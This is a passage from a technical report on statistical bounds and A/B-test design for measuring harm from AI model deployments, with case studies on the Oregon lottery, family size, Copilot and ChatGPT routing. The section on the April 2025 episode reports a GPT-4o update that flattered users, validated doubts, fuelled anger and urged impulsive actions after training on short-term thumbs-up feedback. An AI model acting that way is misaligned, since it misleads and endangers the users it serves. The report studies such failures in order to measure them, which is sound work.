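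Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen tested bounds on the population effect that combine a random instrument with Λ, the limit on how far the served treatment may depend on hidden risk. They subtract a margin of error from the estimated lower bound and add one to the estimated upper bound, so that the resulting interval covers the whole range of possible effects. These intervals worked well at a sample size of 6,000. Intervals that put a margin on both sides of a single bound, to locate it precisely, were less reliable. A developer rarely needs to know exactly where a bound lies, so the first kind of interval is the better choice.

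Their check for a contradiction between Λ and the assumptions about the instrument was much weaker. In one setting, Λ = 1 was false, but the check detected this in only 24% of samples of 6,000. The detection rate rose to 41% in samples of 12,000 and 71% in samples of 24,000. A developer can therefore conclude little from passing such a check unless the sample is large.

### Family size and mothers' employment

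In a 1998 paper, the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans studied whether having a third child keeps mothers out of work. Mothers who choose larger families may differ from others in many ways, so a direct comparison would mislead. Angrist and Evans used whether the first two children were the same sex as an instrument, because this is largely due to chance and parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child.

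Picchetti re-analysed US census data on married mothers aged 21 to 35 in 1980 who had at least two children. In the terms used for the A/B test, Z = 1 if the first two children have the same sex, D = 1 if the mother has three or more children, and Y = 1 if she worked for pay in 1979. Under the original assumptions, Picchetti's 2025 paper finds:

- a complier share of 6.0%
- an effect of assignment of −0.8 percentage points, or −800 per 100,000 mothers
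- a complier effect of −13.2 points.

The breakdown value for the conclusion that a third child reduces employment is c = 0.004. For about half of mothers, the first two children are the same sex. The conclusion fails if that chance was 49.6% instead of 50% for mothers inclined to work, a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.016. The large complier effect does not make the conclusion more robust, because dividing by a complier share of 6% magnifies the bias as much as the effect.

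To judge how large a departure from random assignment is plausible, Picchetti measures how much each recorded trait changes a mother's chance of having a matching pair once the other traits are known. The largest change is 0.011, nearly three times the breakdown value, and he concludes that the finding is not robust. The trait responsible is the sex of one of the two children, and simple arithmetic explains the change. If 51% of babies are boys, a mother whose first child is a boy has a 51% chance of a matching pair, compared with 50% for mothers in general. The benchmark shows that shifts of 0.011 occur, but a trait that causes a shift of this size, whether recorded or hidden, would bias the result much only if it also strongly predicted employment. One candidate for such a hidden trait is a genetic condition that affects both fertility and earnings.

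Picchetti's 2026 paper adds defiers, parents who want two boys or two girls and who try for a third child only if the first two are of different sexes. By his frontier, a defier share of 0.8% could overturn the conclusion. He compares that share with a survey in Peru, in which 1.8% of women had at least three children and said their ideal would have been two of one sex and none of the other.

The comparison makes the finding look weaker than it is. With 0.8% defiers, the conclusion fails only if having a third child causes every defier to go from not working to working. With 1.8% defiers, the complier share would be 7.8%, and the effect on compliers would be zero only if a third child raised employment among defiers by 44 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Small departures from random assignment are a more serious concern here.

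**Why the breakdown value may be zero.** The 2025 paper reports that its breakdown value of 0.004 is not statistically different from zero. A breakdown value is zero if there is no effect even under independence, so uncertainty about whether the effect exists makes the breakdown value uncertain too. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, an effect of 0.8 points could be statistically indistinguishable from zero if the sample had fewer than about 42,000 mothers. With a larger sample, the uncertainty would have to come from how the interval is built, for instance from estimating the bounds separately in many small groups of mothers. More data could show whether the breakdown value is above zero, but it would stay close to 0.004.

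### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In 2008, Oregon held a lottery among uninsured adults waiting for a place in a plan that was part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Winners could apply for the plan. Some never enrolled, and some people who lost got Medicaid by another route.

Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen re-analysed records from 22,170 adults in the Portland area, one per household. The instrument is winning the lottery, the treatment is any Medicaid coverage, and the outcome is at least one emergency department visit between March 2008 and September 2009. They adjusted for age, sex, household size, earlier emergency visits and the lottery draw. The lottery was random among households of the same size, which supports independence. The exclusion restriction would fail if winning made people seek more care for a reason other than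 coverage.

Under the assumptions about the lottery alone, giving Medicaid to everyone rather than to nobody would change the share of adults with an emergency visit by an estimated −23.5 to +51.3 percentage points. The interval's width implies that the lottery changed coverage for only about a quarter of people.

Ignoring hidden differences between people with and without coverage gives a far narrower answer, an increase of 15.8 points with a 95% interval from 14.1 to 17.5. But this requires Λ = 1 within each lottery group, and the paper's check rejects that value if the lottery assumptions hold (p = 0.030). The check does not reject Λ = 1.1 or 1.2.

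At Λ = 1.6, the 95% limits on the population effect are +0.05 and +27.0 points, so they just exclude zero. Two established methods that use the same Λ without the lottery assumptions give limits of −4.9 to +32.2 and −2.0 to +32.8. Their lower limits reach zero at about Λ = 1.38 and 1.49, so the lottery assumptions add a little robustness.

These limits assume that the lottery was fair, so the Oregon analysis tests how the method handles noncompliance. The family-size analysis tests how it handles non-random assignment. A developer with self-selected users and a safety router would have to vary Λ and c together, which neither analysis does.

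### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Researchers often measure sampling error with the bootstrap. They resample the data many times with replacement, recompute the estimate each time, and see how much the results vary. This works when a small change in the data produces a proportional change in the estimate.

The method can fail when a bound is the larger or smaller of two expressions, as it often is. In the invented A/B test at Λ = 17.4, the tuned arm and the old arm each give a lower limit of 38 per 100,000 on the tuned model's harm rate, and the lower bound is the larger of these two limits. In a sample, the tuned arm's limit has a standard error of about 6 per 100,000 and the old arm's about 12. Taking the larger of the two estimates therefore makes the bound about 5 per 100,000 too high on average.

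The bootstrap cannot detect the tie because it treats the sample as the population. If the old arm's estimate happens to fall 15 below the tuned arm's, it will also be lower in most redrawn samples, and the method will treat the tuned arm's value as the true bound. A bigger sample doesn't solve this. With a hundred times as many users, the accidental gap and the sampling error both shrink by a factor of ten, so their ratio stays the same.

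Picchetti's 2026 paper says that the ordinary bootstrap is not valid for his bounds, although his 2025 paper treats it as valid. This matters for the family-size result because the 2025 paper is the source of the conclusion that the estimated breakdown value, 0.004, is indistinguishable from zero. The breakdown value cannot be negative, so its formula switches to zero just below that estimate.

The 2026 paper replaces the ordinary bootstrap with a method that Zheng Fang, Andres Santos, Han Hong and Jessie Li developed. Let θ̂ be the estimated cell rates, θ̂* the rates in a redrawn sample, and φ the formula for the bound. Each redraw contributes the error

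[φ(θ̂ + k(θ̂* − θ̂)) − φ(θ̂)] / k.

The method multiplies each deviation by a factor k, recomputes the bound, and divides the change by k. With k = 1 this is the ordinary bootstrap. A larger k lets the redrawn values cross a gap that arose by chance, so both tied expressions influence the result. The method is valid in large samples only if k grows with the sample size N, but more slowly than √N. If k grew too fast, the redrawn values would also cross real gaps.

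Picchetti sets k to 2 for the samples of 1,000 and 2,000 and for the census data, after that choice performed best in simulations. But a constant k does not satisfy the condition, so the theory does not guarantee his confidence bands for very large samples. A developer with millions of users should choose a k that grows with the sample size and report whether the answer depends on the choice of k.

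Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen avoid resampling and, like Levis and colleagues, either assume that near-ties are rare or smooth the maximum and minimum. In the Oregon data, the limits reach zero at Λ = 1.55 with smoothing and at Λ = 1.60 without it. They also simulated a population in which two-thirds of people belonged to groups with exact ties. With or without smoothing, the outward limits covered the whole interval in 96% to 98% of samples, so ties seem to do little harm to outward limits.

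In the invented test, the tie affects only the end of the interval that represents the largest benefit. The end nearest zero, which determines whether we can conclude that the fine-tune reduces harm, depends on values that are far apart.

### Width from weak assumptions and width from limited data

An interval can be wide because the assumptions allow many effects or because the sample is small. To separate these causes, the following table shows the estimated bounds alongside the 95% limits around them for Oregon and the invented test, assuming random assignment in both.

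| Data and assumptions (per 100,000) | Estimated bounds on the population effect | 95% limits | Share of final width due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, lottery assumptions only | −23,540 to +51,280 | −24,680 to +52,420 | 3% |
| Oregon, with Λ = 1.6 | +2,410 to +24,420 | +50 to +26,980 | 18% |
| Invented test, no limit on Λ | −2,072 to +4,928 | −2,162 to +5,065 | 3% |
| Invented test, with Λ = 20 | −117 to −32 | −148 to about 0 | 43% |

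The estimated bounds for Oregon at Λ = 1.6 follow from the reported ranges for each outcome rate: 37.0% to 54.9% of adults with an emergency visit if everyone had coverage, and 30.5% to 34.6% if nobody did. The 95% limits hold for all values of Λ from 1.2 to 2 at once, so they are a little wider than limits for a single value.

Without a limit on Λ, the Oregon interval would be 75 points wide even with infinitely many adults. Once a developer adds a believable assumption, sampling error accounts for much of the remaining uncertainty. In the invented test, the conclusion that the fine-tune reduces harm across all turns holds up to about Λ = 36 if we ignore sampling error, but only up to about Λ = 20 with 95% limits. A hundred times as many users would narrow the limits at Λ = 20 to −120 and −29 and restore most of the lost robustness.

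More detailed information can widen the final interval. In another simulation, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen split the same instrument into 3, 6 and 10 categories. With more categories, the true bounds narrowed, as expected from theory, but the average confidence limits widened because each category contained fewer of the 6,000 people. A developer who computes bounds for every combination of country, plan and device faces the same trade-off.

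### What carries over to model deployments

A developer's logs are better than the data in these studies because they record both the assigned variant and the served model for every turn, and the developer can look up the assignment rule. The developer can easily compute Picchetti's benchmark from such logs by measuring how much a user's chance of getting the tuned model changes when one recorded trait is added to the others. As with the sex of the first child, the developer should also check whether the trait predicts harm. The benchmark does not measure the influence of a hidden reason for opting in.

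Noncompliance is also likely to be lower in A/B tests. It was about 75% in Oregon and 94% in the family-size data, compared with 7% in the invented test. This difference is the main reason the invented result holds up to a Λ of 20, while the Oregon result holds only up to 1.6. A product that reroutes many conversations would lose this advantage.

The sample sizes in these studies are a weaker guide to the size needed for a test of harm than they seem, because harm is far rarer than the outcomes they measured. About half the mothers worked, and roughly a third to a half of the Oregon adults would visit an emergency department. In the simulations by Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, the outcome rate for a typical person was about 40% without treatment and 75% with it. In the invented test, the rate of harm is about 0.1%, so 200,000 users produce only 170 harmful turns. Precision depends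 much more on the number of harmful turns than on the number of users, so a test of harm needs many users.

The good coverage rates may not carry over either, because they come from samples in which every cell contained hundreds of outcomes, enough for a normal approximation. In the invented test, the two noncompliant cells contain only 10 and 12 harmful turns. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 5 to 18. At Λ = 17.4, the old arm's lower bound on the tuned model's harm rate per 100,000 is 3.8 times that count. This gives a bound of 38, but it could be anywhere from 18 to 70.

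## How AI products assign models to users

To justify a value of c or of the odds factor, a developer has to know how its product assigns models to users. A code editor can assign them almost entirely at random. In a general chat product, the assignment may also depend on the topic of the message, the user's plan, how much they have written that day and what they pick from a menu.

### A test that is close to ideal

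GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett, Ma et al., 2026) describes how a Microsoft team merged three models into one and tested 24 candidates on live VS Code users. For each test, the team drew a small random fraction of eligible users and randomly assigned them, in equal proportions, to the candidate or the system then in use. Most tests ran for at least seven days, and the shortest ran for five. None showed a sample ratio mismatch. The team drew a new sample for each test so that the after-effects of one candidate could not accumulate in one arm of the next.

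With assignment like this, independence holds by design and c is zero. The team measured speed and how often programmers accepted or dismissed suggestions. They did not measure harm, but the same design would work for that, given enough users.

Random assignment did not solve two other problems. The first was separating the model's effect from that of the software around it. When the team changed only the model, users dismissed about 12% more suggestions than with the existing system. When the team also changed four editor settings, users dismissed about 10% fewer than with the existing system. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, but a developer who ran only the second test and attributed the result to the model could have got the sign of the model's own effect wrong. This is a failure of the exclusion restriction, which the team could detect because it tested the model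 both with and without the settings changes.

The second problem was bias from choosing a winner. Gong and colleagues warn that their reported effects may be inflated because the team used the same tests to pick the final models. In the invented A/B test, the standard error of the difference is 13 harmful turns per 100,000. If a developer tried 24 equally good fine-tunes in tests of that size and picked the best-looking one, it would seem about 25 harmful turns per 100,000 better than it is. Retesting the winner on new users removes this bias.

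### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. The company was testing this routing by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that it works message by message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off or easily see when a switch happened.

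The router chooses a model based on signs of distress, so the served model depends on risk. This badly distorts a comparison by served model, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone is assigned the old model, and 1,000 of every 100,000 messages are sensitive. The old model gives harmful replies to 5% of sensitive messages and 0.05% of the rest. The tuned model would reduce both rates by 60%, to 2% and 0.02%. The router sends 900 of the sensitive messages to the tuned model.

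- The tuned model gives 18 harmful replies to 900 messages, or 2,000 per 100,000.
- The old model gives about 55 harmful replies to 99,100 messages, or 55 per 100,000.

The safer model appears 36 times as harmful because it gets the hardest messages.

If the developer assigned users at random and the router follows the same rule in both arms, this routing is noncompliance, and independence still holds. Comparing users by assigned variant gives the effect of assignment, as before. But real routing doesn't quite fit the notation, which assumes one tuned model and one old model.

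**A third model may answer some turns.** Suppose the safety rule in the invented test had sent its 2,000 turns per 100,000 to a third model in both arms. The data would then contain neither the tuned model's nor the old model's replies to those turns. Replies would be missing for 7,000 turns per 100,000 in the tuned arm and 2,000 in the old arm, so the interval for the population effect would be 9,000 per 100,000 wide instead of 7,000.

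**The rule may change or differ between arms.** OpenAI (2025) later described a revised rule that sends sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, a faster chat model, when the user has selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. If the two arms of a test counted as different selections under this rule, the same distressed message would go to a different safety model in each arm, and the effect of assignment would include the difference between those two models. A test that was running when the rule changed would also mix two sets of compliers.

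Dropping the rerouted turns and comparing the rest is safe for the opening message of a user's first conversation in the test, because no earlier reply from either variant could have influenced it. Later in a conversation, dropping them can bias the comparison. If the tuned model calms people down, fewer of its conversations will trigger the router, so a larger number of troubled users will be removed from the old model's arm than from the tuned model's.

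### Menus, limits, rollouts and departures

Other product features can also link the model to the user. Features that influence assignment break independence, while those that act after assignment cause noncompliance or missing data.

| Practice | Fault in the test |
|---|---|
| Users choose a model from a menu, and the developer treats the choice as the assignment | Independence fails |
| Users volunteer for early access | Independence fails |
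| One plan or region gets the new model first | Independence fails |
| Randomly assigned users switch models in the menu | Noncompliance |
| A smaller model takes over when users reach a usage limit | Noncompliance |
| Another model answers during an outage | Noncompliance |
| An outage destroys the records of some turns | Missing data |
| Users leave before the developer samples one of their turns | Missing data |

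Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the menu for pro users within days of launching GPT-5 in August 2025, after users complained about losing a favourite model. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026). Many were attached to its personality, so their harm rate would be a poor guide to the model's harm rate among other users. If even 0.1% of turns in a randomized tuned arm stayed with the old model, those turns alone would add 100 per 100,000 to the width of the population interval, more than the observed difference of 70 per 100,000 in the invented test.

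**Limits and outages.** OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that once users reach their usage limits, a mini version of each model handles the remaining queries. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the ones who used ChatGPT most, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A usage limit may therefore shift risky turns to the mini model. Outages at peak hours are more worrying than outages that affect everyone at random, because they will affect some kinds of users more than others.

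OpenAI also trains the GPT-5 router continuously on signals that include when users switch models. If both arms of a test share such a router, switching by users in one arm can change which model serves users in the other. That breaks the assumption that one user's assignment doesn't affect the replies another user gets.

**Rollouts and volunteers.** *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by thezvi, collects posts in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on launch day that GPT-5 was rolling out to free, Plus, Pro and Team users. If everyone on a plan or in a region gets the same model, adjusting for plan or region can't separate the model's effect from theirs, so it is better to keep a random few per cent of users in each on the old model. After the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Such a phase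 may well uncover faults, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably use it differently from everyone else, so comparing their harm rate with that of other users requires a large c.

**Departures.** A safer model may drive some users away. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Suppose two models are equally safe. In each arm, 10% of users are risky and have 1,020 harmful turns per 100,000, while the rest have 20. If half the risky users in the tuned arm leave before the developer samples a turn, that arm's rate falls from 120 to 73 per 100,000. The apparent reduction of 47 harmful turns per 100,000 would be due entirely to users leaving.

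Sampling each user's first turn after assignment avoids most of this loss. It also avoids the influence of earlier replies in the test. But it misses harm that emerges only in long conversations, where OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken. A developer could use first turns for the main comparison and later turns for a separate, less reliable one.

### The sycophancy episode

All these faults concern who got which model. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test that failed for another reason.

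By that spring, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, the default model, and picked the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then tried these on some users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

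OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed these objections and rolled out HH on April 24 and 25.

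Users quickly complained that the model praised absurd ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test looked favourable partly because it measured nearly what OpenAI had trained the model to produce. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company also examined in its A/B tests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may rate a flattering reply highly even if it leaves them worse off later.

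The comparison also had a weak baseline, because the version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was itself sycophantic. Altman publicly admitted that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Even a test that measured sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG.

If the developer grades no replies for harm, bounds cannot help. The harm rate in each arm could be anything from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000, so the effect of assignment could be anything from −100,000 to +100,000. This interval would stay the same even if c were zero, there were no noncompliance, and the test had millions more users. Such a test would estimate the effect on thumbs-up ratings very precisely, but it would provide no information about harm without an assumption that connects ratings to harm.

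This assumption can easily fail. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the old model's harmful replies but only 2% of the new model's, because the new model's replies are more charming. If harmful replies tripled from 120 to 360 per 100,000 replies, thumbs-down ratings on them would still fall from 12 to about 7 per 100,000 replies.

If the developer has kept the conversations, it can still recover the missing outcome by grading them. A modest sample might be enough for a fault as visible as GPT-4o's flattery. But harm in the invented test is so rare that 1,000 replies from each arm would include, on average, only about one harmful reply in the old arm and 0.5 in the tuned arm.

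### What developers have published

OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process after the rollback, and by August 2025 it was also measuring sycophancy in A/B tests. It has since released some results on other harms, which the following table compares with results from fixed sets of difficult prompts. The GPT-5.1 rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and the last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

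| New model and its predecessor | Problem | On fixed prompts | On live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main, GPT-4o | Sycophancy | Better | 69% less common among free users, 75% among paid users |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5 Instant | Replies to signs of psychosis or mania | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5 Instant | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
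| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking | Replies to signs of psychosis or mania | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant | Self-harm | Worse | No increase seen |

In three of the six rows, the two methods show changes in different directions. They can differ because the fixed prompts are deliberately hard, while the live tests sample ordinary traffic. But the live results are so uncertain that it is hard to tell a real disagreement from noise. OpenAI attributes the wide error bars to the rarity of undesired replies and the small size of the tests.

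OpenAI estimates that about 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If 10% of those received an undesired reply (an invented figure), a test arm of 100,000 messages would contain about five such replies. By a rough calculation, each arm would need about a million messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

The sycophancy result is the most informative. Converting a relative fall into harmful turns per 100,000 requires the old rate. For example, a 69% fall is a reduction of 690 if the old rate was 1,000, but only 69 if it was 100. The odds factor needed for non-random assignment to explain a result, however, depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A fall of 69% gives a factor of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, and a fall of 75% gives 4. Non-random assignment could therefore explain the result among free users only if flattery-prone users' odds of getting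 GPT-5 were at least 3.2 times lower than average. Sampling error would lower this figure by an unknown amount, since OpenAI gives no sample sizes or margins of error with these results.

None of these tests isolates a safety fine-tune. OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Another internal OpenAI test isolated one safety feature, summaries that help ChatGPT recognize risk that builds up over time. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This result shows whether the feature makes ordinary chats worse, but a developer would need to measure harm separately.

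No developer appears to have published a randomized test of a language model's safety fine-tune with the number of users and harmful replies in each arm, so outsiders can't calculate the bounds for any real fine-tune. Randomized tests of other safety measures are public. Twitter, for example, tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before posting it, and found that users in the prompted group posted fewer offensive tweets.

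### Comparing the arms before launch

A developer can use its own logs to estimate c instead of guessing. If both groups had the old model before the launch, any difference between their harm rates in that period must come from the users or from chance.

In the invented example, users later assigned the tuned model had 100 harmful turns per 100,000 in the month before the test, and those later assigned the old model had 115. The developer can subtract this gap from the result and can also use it to calculate a limit. Harm-prone users' odds of being assigned the tuned model were below average by a factor of 1.15, the ratio of the two rates. With equal arms, this corresponds to c = 0.035, and the effect of assignment lies between −82 and −58 per 100,000.

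The ratio is uncertain. With one turn per user and 100,000 users in each arm, its 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.50. A cautious developer would use 1.5, which corresponds to c = 0.10 and an effect between −108 and −38. The conclusion that assignment to the tuned model reduces harm still holds, since it fails only at a factor of 2.4, but sampling error in the new rates uses up much of the remaining margin. Grading ten earlier turns per user would narrow the interval to about 1.06 to 1.25 if harmful turns were independent. They probably aren't, because a few users tend to account for many of them, so the interval would narrow by less.

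This comparison may understate selection, because people who joined after the launch have no earlier turns, and someone who opts in during a personal crisis may have had an uneventful month before it. It may overstate selection if the developer assigned people because of their earlier harmful turns. Some of those turns happened by chance and won't recur, so part of the gap would disappear even if nobody changed models.

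### Measuring what recorded traits do

A developer who uses Picchetti's benchmark also has to know how well each trait predicts harm. Two hypothetical traits show how much this matters. Both shift a user's chance of getting the tuned model by 10 percentage points from the average of 50%. The harm rate across all users is 120 per 100,000 with the old model.

| Trait (invented) | Share of users | Chance of the tuned model | Harm with the old model, per 100,000 | False difference between arms, per 100,000 | Odds factor for harm-prone users |
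|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | 20% | 60% | 60 | −6 | 1.05 |
| Earlier safety flag | 1% | 40% | 4,000 | −16 | 1.14 |

A developer who set c to the shift of 0.10 would be too pessimistic about both traits. Measured by harm, c is only 0.013 for the paid plan and 0.033 for the safety flag. The flag affects one-twentieth as many people as the paid plan, but it matters more because those people account for a third of all harmful turns.

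Comparing users within groups removes the bias from recorded traits, so the benchmark is useful mainly for judging hidden ones. To explain the whole difference of −70, hidden traits would need a combined factor of 2.4. If their effects multiply, that would take about seven hidden traits as strong as the safety flag, all biasing the result in the same direction. This seems unlikely when the developer has recorded the obvious predictors of harm. If it has recorded only country and plan, the benchmark may be small because the traits that matter were not recorded.

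### Checking the group sizes

Suppose a developer plans an even split of a million users and finds 498,000 in the tuned arm and 502,000 in the old one. Something has almost certainly gone wrong with the assignment or the records, even though the shares are 49.8% and 50.2%. Under a fair split, the size of each arm has a standard deviation of 500 users, so a gap of 2,000 from the expected size is four standard deviations. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 16,000 tests.

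The gap between the arms, 4,000 users, is also more than eleven times the difference in harmful turns, which would be about 350 at the invented table's rates (249 in the tuned arm and 602 in the old arm). If the tuned arm had lost 4,000 users and the old arm none, the tuned arm's true harm rate could be anywhere from 50 per 100,000, if none of the missing turns was harmful, to 846, if all of them were. The effect of assignment would then be between −70 and +726 per 100,000.

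The sign would change if more than about 9% of the missing turns were harmful. That is far above any harm rate in the table, but the missing users may not be typical. If the tuned arm's software deleted the records of banned accounts and the old arm's software kept them, the missing turns would include some of the most harmful in the test.

A developer would know to investigate a mismatch this large, but smaller losses can pass the check, as in the test with 200,000 users. In that test, losing 353 users with harmful turns from the tuned arm would account for the whole difference. The gap in size between two such arms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,000 users, so a check with a 5% rate of false alarms would flag this loss only about 6% of the time. Each arm would need about 32 million users for the check to have an 80% chance of catching a loss that could erase the result.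 The check also can't detect equal losses of different people, such as 5,000 frustrated users from one arm and 5,000 random users from the other.

Counting the missing users directly is more reliable. If the server records each assignment as it happens, separately from the conversation logs, the developer can compare the two lists to see which users are missing from each arm, then apply the same worst-case calculation to them.

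## Production measurements of harm before and after a model change

A developer that gives everyone the new model on the same day has no second group for comparison and can only use the weeks before the switch as a baseline. OpenAI has published two sets of harm measurements from ChatGPT that span a change of model. One estimates how far undesired replies fell after a safety update, and the other gives harm rates for four successive models.

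### The October 2025 estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that undesired replies in mental-health conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. The range covers three estimates, one for each topic, and is not a margin of error. The following table lists these estimates alongside OpenAI's other evidence.

| Topic | Messages showing signs of it, per 100,000 | Fall on live traffic | Fall on hard test prompts | Fall according to clinicians |
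|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 10 | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 50 | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 30 | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The live-traffic and test-prompt columns compare the updated model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. The clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o. In every column, OpenAI counted replies that fell short of its detailed guides to good and bad behaviour on the topic. This broad definition may include replies that were incomplete but not dangerous.

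OpenAI's post describes the data in its live comparison as "recent production traffic" but gives no dates, number of graded replies or margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the two versions answered users in the same weeks. Around that time, OpenAI also introduced other safeguards, including wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

OpenAI doesn't report how often the August model gave undesired replies, but the share of messages on each topic limits how far the number of those replies could have fallen. Even if every reply about psychosis or mania had been undesired, a 65% fall would mean 6.5 fewer undesired replies per 100,000 messages. The maximum reductions for suicide and emotional reliance are 32.5 and 24. If one in ten of the August model's replies on these topics had been undesired, the reductions would be a tenth as large. The shares are uncertain, and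 OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them substantially.

The test prompts are better evidence that the model itself improved, because both versions answered the same ones. But they probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different prompts, would score higher on such a test. In an independent 2026 mental health evaluation, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It also found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, although they sometimes struggle with fiction and role-play about suicide. The update very likely helped, but how much of the fall it caused is unknown.

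### Harm rates for four successive models

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) published actual rates of harm from ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They mainly aimed to forecast such rates before a launch, and measured the real ones to check their forecasts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each sampled conversation, using fixed instructions for each category of harm.

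| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Help with non-violent wrongdoing declined steadily, while harassment more than doubled with GPT-5.1, then fell and rose again. A developer could make safety appear to improve or worsen by reporting only one category or one pair of models.

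The rates cover only conversations with the Thinking (reasoning) versions of the four models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive subjects, so the self-harm rate could be different there.

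These restrictions also matter when comparing the study with the October estimate. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. The October update was to GPT-5 Instant, not a Thinking model, so this rise doesn't show that the October improvement disappeared.

Chance can't explain the largest changes. The study lists about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. With 200,000 turns per model, the rise in harassment from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000 has a 95% margin of error of about ±14. The later fall to 56.0 has a margin of about ±16, so it could be chance. These margins may be too wide for GPT-5, because the study reports an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for that model. That rate is impossible with 200,000 turns, since a single case would give a rate of 0.5.

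### Why a before-and-after difference is not an effect

Suppose the invented developer had switched everyone from the old model to the tuned one, and harm had fallen from 120 to 50 per 100,000. The difference has two parts:

E[Y(1) | after] − E[Y(0) | before] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | after] + (E[Y(0) | after] − E[Y(0) | before]).

The first term on the right is the tuned model's effect on the later turns. The term in brackets is drift, the change in harm that would have happened if the old model had stayed in place. If the old model's rate would have fallen to 90 because fewer people were asking risky questions, the effect is −40 and drift accounts for the other −30.

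In a before-and-after comparison, the date determines which model users get, so independence requires that users and their questions were equally risky in both periods. This is hard to believe over several months. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the GPT-5 sample runs from August to November 2025, and the GPT-5.2 sample covers the winter holidays. The product changes too, and a new model influences what people ask next.

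Williams and colleagues compared the variation in harm rates during each model's deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during deployments, so the variation within a deployment does not reflect only changes in users.

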